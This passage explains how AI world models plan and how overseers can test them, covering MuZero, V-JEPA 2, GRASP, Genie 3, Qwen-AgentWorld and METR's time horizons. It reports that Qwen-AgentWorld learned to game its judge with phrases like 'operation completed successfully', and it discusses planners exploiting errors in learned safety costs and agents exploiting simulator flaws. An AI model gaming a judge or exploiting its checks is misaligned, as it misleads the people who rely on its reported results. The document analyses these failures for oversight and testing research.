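Suppose MuZero is playing an arcade game and can either grab a nearby coin or climb a ladder. Its policy gives the coin a probability of 0.55 and the ladder 0.45. The discount factor is 0.9.

The search runs many simulations, each of which follows a path of actions through the model and stops at the first state it has not yet examined. At each state along the way, it takes the action with the highest score:

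score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N_all / (1 + N)

Q is the average return that the search has found for the action so far, or 0 if it hasn't tried the action. P is the policy's probability for the action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_all is the total for all actions in that state. The full formula has one more term, which is negligible in small searches. The second part of the score favours actions that have a high probability under the policy but that the search has tried relatively few times.

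| Simulation | Path | Predicted rewards | Value of last state | Return for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
| 2 | ladder | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| 3 | ladder, then jump | 0, then 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.80 |

The first simulation tries the coin, which then scores 0.19 + 1.25 × 0.55 × 1/2 = 0.53. The untried ladder scores 1.25 × 0.45 = 0.56, so the second simulation tries the ladder. The ladder then scores 0.85 and the coin 0.68, so the third simulation climbs the ladder again and looks one step further, where the model predicts that a jump earns 0.8.

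After three simulations, the search has tried the ladder twice, with an average return of 0.63, and the coin once, with 0.19. MuZero picks its real move in proportion to how often the search tried each option, so it climbs the ladder with a probability of two thirds. Training then moves the policy's probability for the ladder from 0.45 towards two thirds, so the next search starts from a better guess. MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

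### What MuZero achieved, and where its model fails

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, without being given the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's. The best earlier agent, R2D2, had scored 1,921 percent without a world model. MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

In Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as AlphaZero's perfect simulator, even when searches ran for ten seconds per move instead of the tenth of a second used in training. In Atari, extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. By the end of training, the policy alone provided most of the benefit of search.

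An overseer inspecting MuZero's search tree would see sequences of moves with visit counts and expected scores, but could not read the latent states as board positions. Some branches would break the rules of the game, because MuZero checks legality only for the move it is about to make. Deeper in the tree, the search can even continue past the end of the game. This doesn't seem to weaken MuZero's play, because the policy quickly learns not to propose moves that never occur.

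Strong play also doesn't show that the model is accurate in general. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared predicted rewards with real ones for MuZero agents trained on two small control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and on the Atari game Breakout. The models were accurate a step or two ahead, but their errors grew with the length of the prediction, even for the agents' usual behaviour. Predictions were also worse for action sequences the agent was less likely to take. On the two control tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents found later.

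He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search explored all actions evenly. This search failed completely on the lander and in Breakout. On the pole it partly worked, but much less well than the same search in the true simulator. Besides saving time, the policy therefore keeps the search among actions the model has seen, much as Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human behaviour does.

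This matters for oversight because people often want to know what would have happened if the agent had done something it would not choose to do, such as brake. A model like MuZero's is least reliable on those questions. The study covered three simple environments, and its planning tests replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play to isolate the model's contribution. The Go result suggests that a model can be good enough for very deep search, but the policy also guided that search.

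### Predicting descriptions instead of pixels

MuZero learns only what helps it predict rewards and choose moves in one game. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed an agent that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it, and would use that knowledge to search for ways to reach whatever goal it had at the time. Wollowski (2024) summarises LeCun's position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, under the same title, and quotes his aim of behaviour driven by "intrinsic objectives, rather than by hard-wired programs, external supervision, or external rewards".

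In a colloquium talk, LeCun (2022) divided an agent into six modules. The perception module estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. The cost module computes the agent's "discomfort" in each predicted state, and the actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a configurator, which sets up the rest for each task.

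Some details of a scene are unpredictable, so LeCun wants the world model to be a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts a network's description of the missing or future part of a scene instead of its pixels. In video of a ball rolling across a lawn, the description can leave out the exact position of each blade of grass, which is unpredictable, and keep the ball's predictable path.

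In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built a large version at Meta. They trained it on 22 million samples, made up of more than a million hours of internet video and a million still images. Training hides patches of each clip. An encoder with about a billion parameters turns the visible patches into numerical descriptions, and a smaller network predicts the descriptions of the hidden patches. A second copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the correct descriptions.

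The second copy's weights are not trained directly but are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's. This keeps the two from simply adjusting to each other and giving every clip the same description.

At this point the model can fill gaps in a video, but it cannot predict the effect of an action. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The clips came from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating such arms by remote control, and had no labels for the task, the reward, or whether the attempt succeeded. Each action is a list of seven numbers for the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening. The new predictor takes the description of the current frame, the gripper's position and an action, and estimates the description of the next frame, a quarter of a second later.

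### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

People give the robot its goal as a photograph, as in the trailer example. With z for the description of the present camera image and z_goal for that of the photograph, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_H; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where P is the predicted description after H actions, s is the gripper's position, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two descriptions.

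The search uses the *cross-entropy method*. It samples many random action sequences, runs each through the model, keeps those that end closest to the goal, and samples the next batch near them. After several rounds, it averages the best sequences. The arm carries out the first action of that average, and then the system replans.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data. When the goal was to move the gripper to a target position, it got within 4 centimetres. It picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15 percent of attempts with the cup and 10 percent with the box. These figures are rough because each laboratory ran only ten attempts per task, but the gap is large.

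V-JEPA 2's search took about 16 seconds per action. Planning with the video generator Cosmos took about four minutes per action and worked less well, which supports LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2 is still slow, since an 18-step pick-and-place attempt takes nearly five minutes of computing.

People had also broken the long task into short ones, as with Dreamer 4's list of instructions, so the robot did not plan the whole job. They supplied three photographs as goals, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished placement. The system worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four.

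Those photographs are the most useful part of the system for an overseer, because anyone can see what the robot is trying to bring about and replace the picture with another. An overseer can also read the proposed actions, which are movements in centimetres and degrees, but not the predicted result, which is a grid of about 360,000 numbers. People can train a decoder to turn the grid into a picture, but the planner compares the numbers, so two futures that look the same in the picture may still get different scores.

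A goal photograph also shows only how the movement should end. If the arm knocks over a glass outside the camera's view on its way to the cup, the final image can still match the goal photograph.

### Why long plans are hard to search

The cross-entropy method needs only a score for each plan, but it works less well as plans get longer. A plan of fifty actions with two numbers each has a hundred numbers to choose, and random guesses rarely get all of them right. When the world model is a neural network, the planner can instead compute the gradient of the final error, which is how that error would change with a small change in each action. It can then adjust all the actions at once to reduce the error.

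Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, describe three ways in which this breaks down on long plans.

**Ill-conditioning.** An early action affects the final predicted state only through every later step of the model. Each step multiplies a small difference by the sensitivity L. In a 50-step plan with L = 1.1, changing the first action can affect the final state about 107 times as much as an equal change to the last action. With L = 0.9, the effect is about 0.006 times as large. An adjustment small enough for the most sensitive action hardly changes the others.

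The gradient-based planner can get stuck in a local minimum, because a good plan often has to move away from the goal first. To push a block round a wall, for example, the pusher must first leave the direct line. Every small change to the direct route increases the predicted distance to the goal, so the planner keeps the route that stops at the wall.

Tiny changes to a learned model's input state can drastically change its predictions. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and altered them very slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that the system would reach the goal in a single step without taking any action. Image classifiers have the same weakness and can misidentify an object after an almost invisible change to the photograph.

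### GRASP's three remedies

Psenka and colleagues built the GRASP planner to deal with these problems. LeCun and Michael Rabbat, who both worked on V-JEPA 2, also co-wrote the paper.

GRASP first makes the intermediate states of a plan into quantities it can adjust, alongside the actions. Call these virtual states s₁, s₂ and so on. The planner starts with states spaced along a line from start to goal, plus some noise, and tries to reduce the gaps between each virtual state and the one the model predicts from the state before:

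gap = Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_(t+1)‖²

F is the world model. Each term applies the model only once, so no gradient has to pass through 50 applications in a row, and a computer can evaluate all the steps in parallel. When every gap is zero, the plan is consistent with the model from start to finish.

The second remedy adds random noise to the virtual states during the search. The first guess may run straight through a wall, and the noise helps the search jump to a route around it.

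Third, GRASP uses the model to adjust actions but blocks the brittle gradients that would flow back through the model's input states. This prevents it from closing a gap by moving a state to where the model's predictions are wrong. Without those gradients, the plan tends to settle wherever the current actions lead, so GRASP adds a second term that pulls every one-step prediction towards the goal.

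Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable objective can ignore the state gradients and also have its lowest points only at plans that are possible under the model. GRASP ignores those gradients, so every hundred rounds it runs the whole plan from the real starting state and makes 25 small corrections by ordinary gradient descent. At 40 steps, GRASP's success rate was 59.0 percent. It fell to 1.6 percent without these corrections, to 46.6 percent when the state gradients were allowed to flow, and to 54.8 percent without the noise.

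The table shows success rates, in percent, on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. Each figure comes from 500 attempts. LatCo is an earlier method that also adjusts intermediate states.

| Planned steps | Cross-entropy method | Gradient descent | LatCo | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| 20 | 96.0 | 88.4 | 55.2 | 89.2 |
| 30 | 76.0 | 69.0 | 35.4 | 75.2 |
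| 40 | 61.4 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 59.0 |
| 50 | 30.2 | 37.6 | 4.2 | 43.4 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 2.0 | 26.2 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

On plans of up to 40 steps, GRASP succeeds no more often than the cross-entropy method, though it is often faster. From 50 steps on, it is clearly better. Its successful searches at 50 steps took a median of 15 seconds, compared with 96 for the cross-entropy method. At 80 steps, however, GRASP still fails nine times out of ten.

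A plan counts as a success in this table if the learned model predicts that the block arrives, whether or not a real block would. The figures therefore measure how well each planner searches, and a plan that works only because of an error in the model would still count. They are weak evidence of how well the planners would control real objects.

Other researchers have tried to improve the world model instead of the planner. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) notes that developers train a world model to predict the next state but then use it to find actions. Extra training data generated for finding actions let gradient-based planning match or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Psenka and colleagues likewise expect that smoother latent states would make much of GRASP's machinery unnecessary.

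GRASP's partly finished plans would mislead an overseer because they can include impossible events, such as a block passing through a wall. The overseer should instead check a full run of the final actions from the real starting state.

### Safety as part of the objective

LeCun has argued in talks and interviews that planners of this kind offer a direct route to safe AI. The agent acts by minimising an objective, so people can write safety into that objective. For a planner like V-JEPA 2's, this would mean minimising

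distance from predicted end to goal + w × Σ c(z_k)

where c(z_k) is the predicted harm at step k of the plan and w sets how much it counts. People could also impose a hard limit and reject any plan in which c is above it.

A planner applies its safety constraint to every plan it considers, including plans for goals nobody anticipated, and people could tighten that constraint without retraining anything. Training a language model to refuse dangerous requests makes bad outputs less likely, but an unusual wording may still produce one. V-JEPA 2's planner already has a simple constraint, which limits each movement it commands to about 13 centimetres. The researchers added it because the model had seen few larger movements, not for safety.

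Writing c is one source of difficulty. A rule such as "do not frighten the patient" is harder to express than one that keeps a gripper out of a marked zone. If c is a weighted penalty, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If it is a hard limit, the planner sometimes finds no permitted plan, so people need to decide in advance what the robot does in that case. LeCun's cost module also includes a critic, so part of the objective would be learned and would have its own errors.

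The constraint also protects people only while the agent searches. Planning takes 16 seconds per action, so developers have a strong reason to train a fast policy to copy the planner's choices, and MuZero's policy shows that this can work well. Such a policy may have learned to respect the old constraint, but changing c would no longer change what it does.

If a network predicts the harm, a planner can lower the total by finding a safe plan or by finding one whose harm the network fails to predict. The second is model exploitation applied to the safety term. GRASP's experiments show how easily a small change of state can produce whatever prediction the optimiser is set to reach, and the tests of MuZero show that predictions are worst for unfamiliar actions. Better search makes such exploitation more likely unless something keeps the planner close to situations like those in the model's training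 data.

### The hidden obstacle

A more basic objection is that the constraint can act only on what the latent state contains. Wang and colleagues call a state sufficient for a task if it retains everything needed to predict the reward of any plan, and sufficient for safety if it retains everything needed to predict the harm. Two situations can offer the same reward for every plan but differ in the harm those plans would cause, and a state that is sufficient only for the task may not distinguish them.

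In one example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden behind another object. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. By the time the obstacle comes into view, the robot may be unable to stop.

A made-up example shows why a stronger constraint doesn't help. A warehouse robot can take a short route of 4 metres or a long one of 6. A crate blocks the short route, but a shelf hides it, so the latent state is the same as it would be with no crate. The planner minimises the distance plus a penalty of 100 for a predicted collision. The model predicts no collision on either route, so the planner scores them 4 and 6 and takes the short one. Raising the penalty to a million wouldn't change the choice, because the penalty is added only when the model predicts a collision.

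The same holds for any function c of the latent state, however carefully people design it. If an encoder φ maps two histories h and h′ to the same latent state, then c(φ(h)) = c(φ(h′)), even if only one of the histories contains a crate.

MuZero's design is the most exposed to this problem. It trains its latent state to predict rewards, values and policies, so nothing in training preserves a fact that never affected them. V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from video without a task, and it probably retains much more. But it learns to drop what it cannot predict, which can include things that matter a great deal for safety, such as a toddler wandering across the floor. Its planning formula also starts the search from a description of the current image alone, which omits a crate that disappeared behind a shelf a second earlier.

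LeCun's defenders can reasonably reply that the objection applies to every agent that acts on incomplete information, including human drivers, and that a constraint can be useful even if it is not enough by itself. Developers can also address the missing information by giving the model a memory. They can train it to predict safety costs, as SafeDreamer does, so that the latent state has to retain whatever those costs depend on. Replanning after every action also helps, provided the robot moves slowly enough to stop when the crate appears.

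People can also test for what is missing. Assran and colleagues measured how much V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder had captured by training small networks, called probes, to recognise actions from its descriptions. A safety team could train probes to find crates, cables or people in the same way. If a good probe cannot find a crate, the team should assume that the constraint won't either. (A probe that succeeds shows only that the information is there, not that the planner's cost function uses it.)

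The most convincing fix is for the constraint to penalise plans that enter space the robot has not recently seen to be empty, instead of space where the model predicts an obstacle. The planner would then treat the area behind the shelf as blocked until a camera shows it to be empty. This requires a state that records which places the robot has seen, such as a map of occupied, empty and unknown space, and it makes the robot slower and more hesitant.

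This reply works for hazards that people have anticipated, because they can train for them, probe for them and map them. It is much weaker for unanticipated hazards, which neither the training nor the probes would cover. Formal checks of a plan, discussed in a later section, have the same weakness if they rely on the same latent state. Limits on speed, force and reach are less ambitious, but people can enforce them with separate sensors, and they still work when the model no longer represents the crate.

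## Genie 3 and Qwen-AgentWorld as places to train and test agents

A world model can also serve as an environment for agents that did not help build it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a person or an agent can move through. Qwen-AgentWorld, from Alibaba's Qwen team, generates the text that a computer would return in response to an agent's actions. Both let developers put an agent in situations that would be expensive or dangerous to set up for real. The value of the results depends on how closely the generated environment matches reality in the ways that matter to the agent.

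### Generating a scene as someone moves through it

A Genie 3 session starts with a text prompt, such as "a flooded warehouse at night". The user then steers through the scene, and the model generates each new frame from the prompt, the frames so far and the latest action. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that the model produces 24 frames a second at 720p, fast enough to explore in real time.

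Genie 3 keeps a tree in place by referring back to earlier frames when the user returns to it. Unlike some other methods, it has no explicit three-dimensional model of the scene. Its visual memory covers up to a minute, or about 1,440 frames, compared with 9.6 seconds for Dreamer 4's world model. Scenes stay largely consistent for a few minutes, although small inaccuracies tend to build up, as in any rollout.

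The user can also type in changes while the scene is running, such as a storm or a new character. A tester could use this to make a pedestrian appear in front of a robot.

DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual worlds. The researchers gave SIMA a goal in each generated scene, and SIMA sent navigation actions to Genie 3. Genie 3 did not receive the goal, so it could not use it to steer the scene towards success. The announcement gives examples of these runs but no success rates, so it shows that an agent can operate in such scenes, but not that it behaves the same way elsewhere.

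Genie 3's stated limits rule out many safety tests. An agent can do little except move around, because many changes to a scene have to come from typed instructions. The model does not reliably simulate several independent agents interacting, which a test in a crowd would require. It cannot reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, so a city could not rely on it to test a delivery robot at a particular junction. Signs are often illegible unless the prompt supplies their wording. A session lasts only a few minutes, much less than a robot's working shift.

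### A language model that stands in for a computer

Many agents work by typing commands, calling programs and reading web pages, so they don't need a visual simulation of the world. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to simulate the systems these agents interact with. The model receives a description of the environment, the history of actions and responses, and the agent's new action, then predicts how the real system would respond.

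Qwen-AgentWorld covers seven kinds of environment: terminals, software development, web search, external tools, websites, Android phones and desktop computers. For websites, phones and desktops, it uses text descriptions of the screen instead of images.

Predicting a response can take several steps of reasoning, which the model writes out before it gives its prediction. In one example, an agent requests data from a server on its own machine and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The model has to infer that the server software is missing, so the server never started, the request returns nothing, and the formatting program stops with a particular error.

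The training data include more than 10 million recorded interactions. Some come from agents that the Qwen team ran on its own machines, and others from public recordings of terminal sessions and tool use. Training has three stages:

1. The model learns to predict the recorded responses token by token. It also reads specialist material on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity, because simulating a hospital's computer system requires some medical knowledge.
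2. It trains on 7,094 examples that include written reasoning.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples rewards good predictions. A language-model judge scores their format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Automatic checks with a right-or-wrong answer supply a tenth of the reward.

During the third stage, the model learned to game the judge by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions. In a test environment, these phrases could hide an agent's failure. Zuo and colleagues countered this by using the automatic checks and requiring an exact match wherever only one response is correct. They also showed the judge only the predicted response, without the reasoning before it.

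### How close the predictions come

To measure accuracy, the researchers recorded Claude Opus 4.6 and other agents doing tasks in real environments. They gave each simulator the real history up to some point and asked it to predict the environment's next response. A judge, GPT-5.2, then compared the prediction with the real response.

The larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld scored 58.7 out of 100 on 2,170 such predictions. It scored 54.7 before being trained as a simulator, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. Qwen-AgentWorld did best on software development (68.5) and worst on web search (37.8), where it has to supply facts from pages it cannot see.

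A lead of less than half a point on a benchmark that the developers built themselves is weak evidence. On a second set of tests, which relies mainly on automatic checks, Qwen-AgentWorld got 67.1 percent right. The paper's text ranks the model second on these tests, but the paper's table puts it fourth, behind GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This second set is more informative for safety testers because it separates three abilities that a test environment needs. The table shows the percentage of checks that Qwen-AgentWorld passed in two of its seven environments.

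| What the simulator had to do | Terminal | Software development |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an instruction about the simulated conditions | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Return an error where the real system did | 77.7 | 62.5 |
| Show the effects of earlier actions | 51.2 | 57.1 |

Zuo and colleagues selected cases that depend on these abilities, so the figures are not error rates for an ordinary step. The figures still point to practical problems. A tester can tell the simulator to run out of disk space halfway through an installation, but has to check that it did before counting the run as a pass. The simulator may also show an agent succeeding at something impossible or, in a long run, bring back a file that the agent deleted.

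The main benchmark score is less informative about long runs because the model makes every prediction from the real history, so its mistakes cannot accumulate as they do in a rollout.

The judge also accepts any plausible response about details that could not be predicted from the model's input, such as which files were already on the machine. That is reasonable for a general practice environment, but a high score therefore does not show that the simulator matches any particular company's computers.

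### Agents trained in simulation

Agents learn useful skills in these simulations. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents that handle email, schedules, files and similar tasks. Zuo and colleagues expanded a small set of OpenClaw recordings into 4,000 simulated environments and trained an agent in them. Its score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of such tasks and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When an ordinary Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 66.7 and 47.8, so the quality of the simulator matters.

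In a second experiment, the researchers trained agents in simulation to use external tools, then tested them on real software. Training in the plain simulation had little effect, with one benchmark score falling from 32.4 to 31.5 and the other rising from 21.5 to 24.6. The researchers then gave the simulator detailed instructions for each task, including faults to introduce, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results. Agents trained this way scored 36.1 and 33.8 on the same two benchmarks.

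The most direct comparison between simulated and real training used web search. One copy of an agent trained with a live search engine, while another trained with search results that Qwen-AgentWorld invented for fictional worlds, including one where 430 people have moved to Mars. Fictional worlds have an advantage because the agent cannot answer from memory and will not mistake invented results for facts about the real world. Over the first 60 training steps, the agent trained on fiction reached 50.3 percent on a benchmark of real web research, compared with 45.6 percent for the agent trained on live search.

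The reason is that the researchers had told the simulator to leave the full answer out of its search summaries, so the agent had to open the pages. Both agents opened about 2.5 pages per task at the start of training. By the end, the one trained on fiction opened 4.0 and the other 1.5. The simulator therefore taught a useful habit by giving less information than a real search engine would. A safety test, however, needs an environment in which the agent behaves as it will in use.

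These experiments show that skills carry over from simulation, but they don't show whether an agent's score in the simulation predicts its score outside it. To test that, researchers would have to run the same group of agents in both settings and compare the results. SIMPLER's simulated robot scenes did well in such a comparison, but they don't use learned dynamics, so their success says little about generated environments.

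Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates would not show that a robot is safe, because the simulator could still understate how often the robot fails. Suppose four robots succeed in 95, 90, 85 and 80 percent of simulated runs, and in 80, 70, 60 and 50 percent of real ones. The simulated results rank the robots correctly, so a developer can use them to choose the best. But that robot fails in 20 percent of real runs, four times its failure rate in simulation.

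### When an agent should trust its simulator

An agent can also consult a simulator while it works, which is another way to compare predictions with reality. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dual-Frontier* with two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each agent answered requests by choosing a function for a program to run and filling in the details. Qwen-AgentWorld then proposed a revised answer and predicted its consequences.

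The researchers compared several rules for accepting revisions, all applied to the same proposals. The table shows the percentage of requests with a completely correct final answer on three public benchmarks.

| Agent and benchmark | Agent alone | Accept every revision | Accept if predicted to be better | Dual-Frontier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BFCL v4 | 69.1 | 22.5 | 65.4 | 78.1 |
| Llama, API-Bank | 65.0 | 66.7 | 94.6 | 98.6 |
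| Llama, NexusRaven | 56.3 | 63.2 | 93.7 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3, BFCL v4 | 76.4 | 21.9 | 67.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3, API-Bank | 71.3 | 67.5 | 95.1 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3, NexusRaven | 74.2 | 62.6 | 94.4 | 97.8 |

Accepting every revision made the agent worse in four of the six cases. It helped only Llama, on the two benchmarks where Llama did worst alone. Accepting only the revisions that Qwen-AgentWorld predicted to be better gave large gains on API-Bank and NexusRaven. But this made both agents worse on BFCL v4, because Qwen-AgentWorld too often ranked the original and revised answers wrongly.

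The Dual-Frontier rule demands a margin of safety. It accepts a revision only if

S − B − ξ > 0

where S is the predicted advantage, averaged over repeated predictions. B is an allowance for errors in the world model, and ξ is an allowance for chance variation between the repeated predictions. To set B, the researchers compared predicted advantages with the correct answers on a fifth of the requests and tested the rule on the rest. If S is 0.30, B is 0.25 and ξ is 0.10, the margin is −0.05 and the agent keeps its original answer. If the simulator is more reliable on that kind of request and B is only 0.10, the margin is 0.10 and the agent accepts the revision.

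However, the published figures are inconsistent. On BFCL v4, the rule accepted revisions for 53.6 percent of Qwen3's requests, and only 21.9 percent of all the revisions were correct. Even if Qwen3's own answer was right in every remaining case, the total could not exceed 21.9 + 46.4 = 68.3 percent, but the paper reports 79.4 percent. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or measure something other than what the paper describes. This weakens the whole comparison, including the evidence that trusting the simulator does harm.

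A separate experiment used artificial worlds far simpler than a computer or a street. Each had 16 states, and the researchers could calculate the true result of every choice. Accepting every change that was predicted to help did harm in 5.1 percent of 11,520 requests, and the Dual-Frontier rule cut this to 0.3 percent.

Zhu and colleagues prove that a very accurate model can still score the worse of two nearly equal actions higher, much as it can rank two policies wrongly. This result, which underlies the rule, does not depend on the benchmark figures.

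They also prove that watching an agent fail may not reveal whether its world model caused the failure. Suppose a robot takes route A and earns 5 points, as its world model predicted, when it could have earned 8. The model may have undervalued route B, which was worth 8. Or the model may have been right about B, but the robot's search never considered route C, which was worth 8. The record of the robot driving along A is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires trying the routes it did not take.

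### What a pass in simulation is worth

Simulation lets testers stage events that would be unacceptable in reality, such as a child running in front of a forklift or an agent receiving permission to delete a hospital's records. They can repeat the event with small variations until something goes wrong, and find out what happens when someone presses the stop button. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, points out that stopping immediately can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

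A failure in even an imperfect simulator is useful because it gives engineers a specific situation to check in reality. A pass is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues argue that its value depends on whether the simulation covers the conditions the system will meet and whether the simulator is sufficiently independent of the system being tested.

To test how a robot handles a condition, a simulator must reproduce the condition's physical effects as well as its appearance. Suppose a generated warehouse has a realistic puddle on the floor, but the robot's wheels grip as if the floor were dry. The robot will pass ten thousand "wet floor" tests and may still slide into someone on a real wet floor. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can conceal errors of this kind in physics and causation. Testers can look for these errors by changing one cause at a time. If adding water doesn't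 lengthen the simulated braking distance, the tests don't measure how the robot handles spills. If it does, a few measurements on a real wet floor would show whether the increase is about the right size.

Independence matters because a simulator can share the agent's mistakes. Zuo and colleagues describe an agent that, while setting up a mail server, assumed the server determines where to deliver a message before checking whether the recipient exists. Real servers of that type check the recipient first, so the server kept rejecting the messages and the agent ran out of time. A simulator with the same error would have accepted them, and the agent would have passed.

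The simulator's accuracy does not show whether it shares the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent and the simulator each misunderstand 10 percent of situations. If their mistakes are independent, the simulator is right about 90 percent of the situations the agent gets wrong, and can expose those errors. If they learned from the same data and misunderstand the same situations, the simulator exposes none of the agent's errors, even though it is still 90 percent accurate.

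Developers have a reason to use one model as both simulator and agent. When Zuo and colleagues trained a model to simulate environments, it also became a better agent, and its score on a benchmark of terminal tasks rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent. But a model used for both jobs would be tested in an environment it generates itself. An agent trained in a simulator also needs testing somewhere else, because it may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors.

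For software agents, an isolated real computer is often the better test environment, because its responses do not depend on a language model's predictions. Simulated environments make more sense for systems that developers cannot copy or safely interact with. For robots, a simulator based on physical equations can be used to check the results from a learned one. It has errors too, but Wang and colleagues note that its assumptions may be explicit, while a learned simulator depends on how well its training data generalise. Agreement between two such different simulators is better evidence than many more successful tests in one of them.

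Testers still need real trials, including some of the situations the agent passed in simulation, because checking only the failures would never uncover a false pass. They also need to repeat the testing when the system changes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* cautions that evidence about one robot, task or configuration may not hold after a significant change. A new gripper or a software update can make an old pass irrelevant.

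## How long a task language-model agents can finish

Language-model agents can do long jobs, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, from a single instruction at the start. Dreamer 4 and V-JEPA 2 needed more guidance for much shorter jobs. Dreamer 4 was given a list of 25 instructions to look for a diamond, and V-JEPA 2 was given three photographs to move a cup. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a job language-model agents can finish. The same data show how often the agents fail, which matters at least as much when deciding how long to leave one unsupervised.

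### From human working times to a success curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents.

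A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. The current set has about 230 tasks, from questions that take a person one second to jobs that take more than 20 hours.

An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR plots the success rate against the logarithm of task length, which gives every doubling in length the same width on the chart. It fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

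p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t. The curve passes through 50 percent at length h, which is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the task length for any success rate:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The horizon is an amount of serial human labour, as METR (2026) stresses in a note on the method's limitations. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A long list of short jobs does not count as a long task. Under the rules in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system is hard to divide this way, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier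 fixes.

### One curve, from five hours to seven seconds

On METR's original set of 170 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. At 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), which makes β about 0.58. With β and h known, the curve gives a prediction for every task length. On a one-hour task, it implies a success rate of about 71 percent, and on an eight-hour task about 43 percent. Read the other way, it gives these lengths:

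| Success rate | Task length for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 289 minutes |
| 80 percent | 27 minutes |
| 90 percent | 7 minutes |
| 95 percent | 2 minutes |
| 99 percent | 7 seconds |

The 99 percent horizon in the last row is at best a rough estimate. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. The logistic curve also fits short tasks badly. It predicts almost certain success on them, but language models occasionally fail at trivial tasks, and these failures flatten the whole curve.

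*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) shows how much the fitted curve affects these estimates. The analysis changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 percent horizon dropped from twelve hours to nine, because the curve could now fall more steeply. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

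The shape of the curve is also in doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a curve that slopes evenly through that range will be misleading when extrapolated to tasks of a few seconds.

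The gap between the first two rows of the table remains despite these objections. The task length falls from nearly five hours at a 50% success rate to under half an hour at 80%. Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended will usually want a success rate above 80%, and the headline figure is of little use for estimating how long a task can be at that rate.

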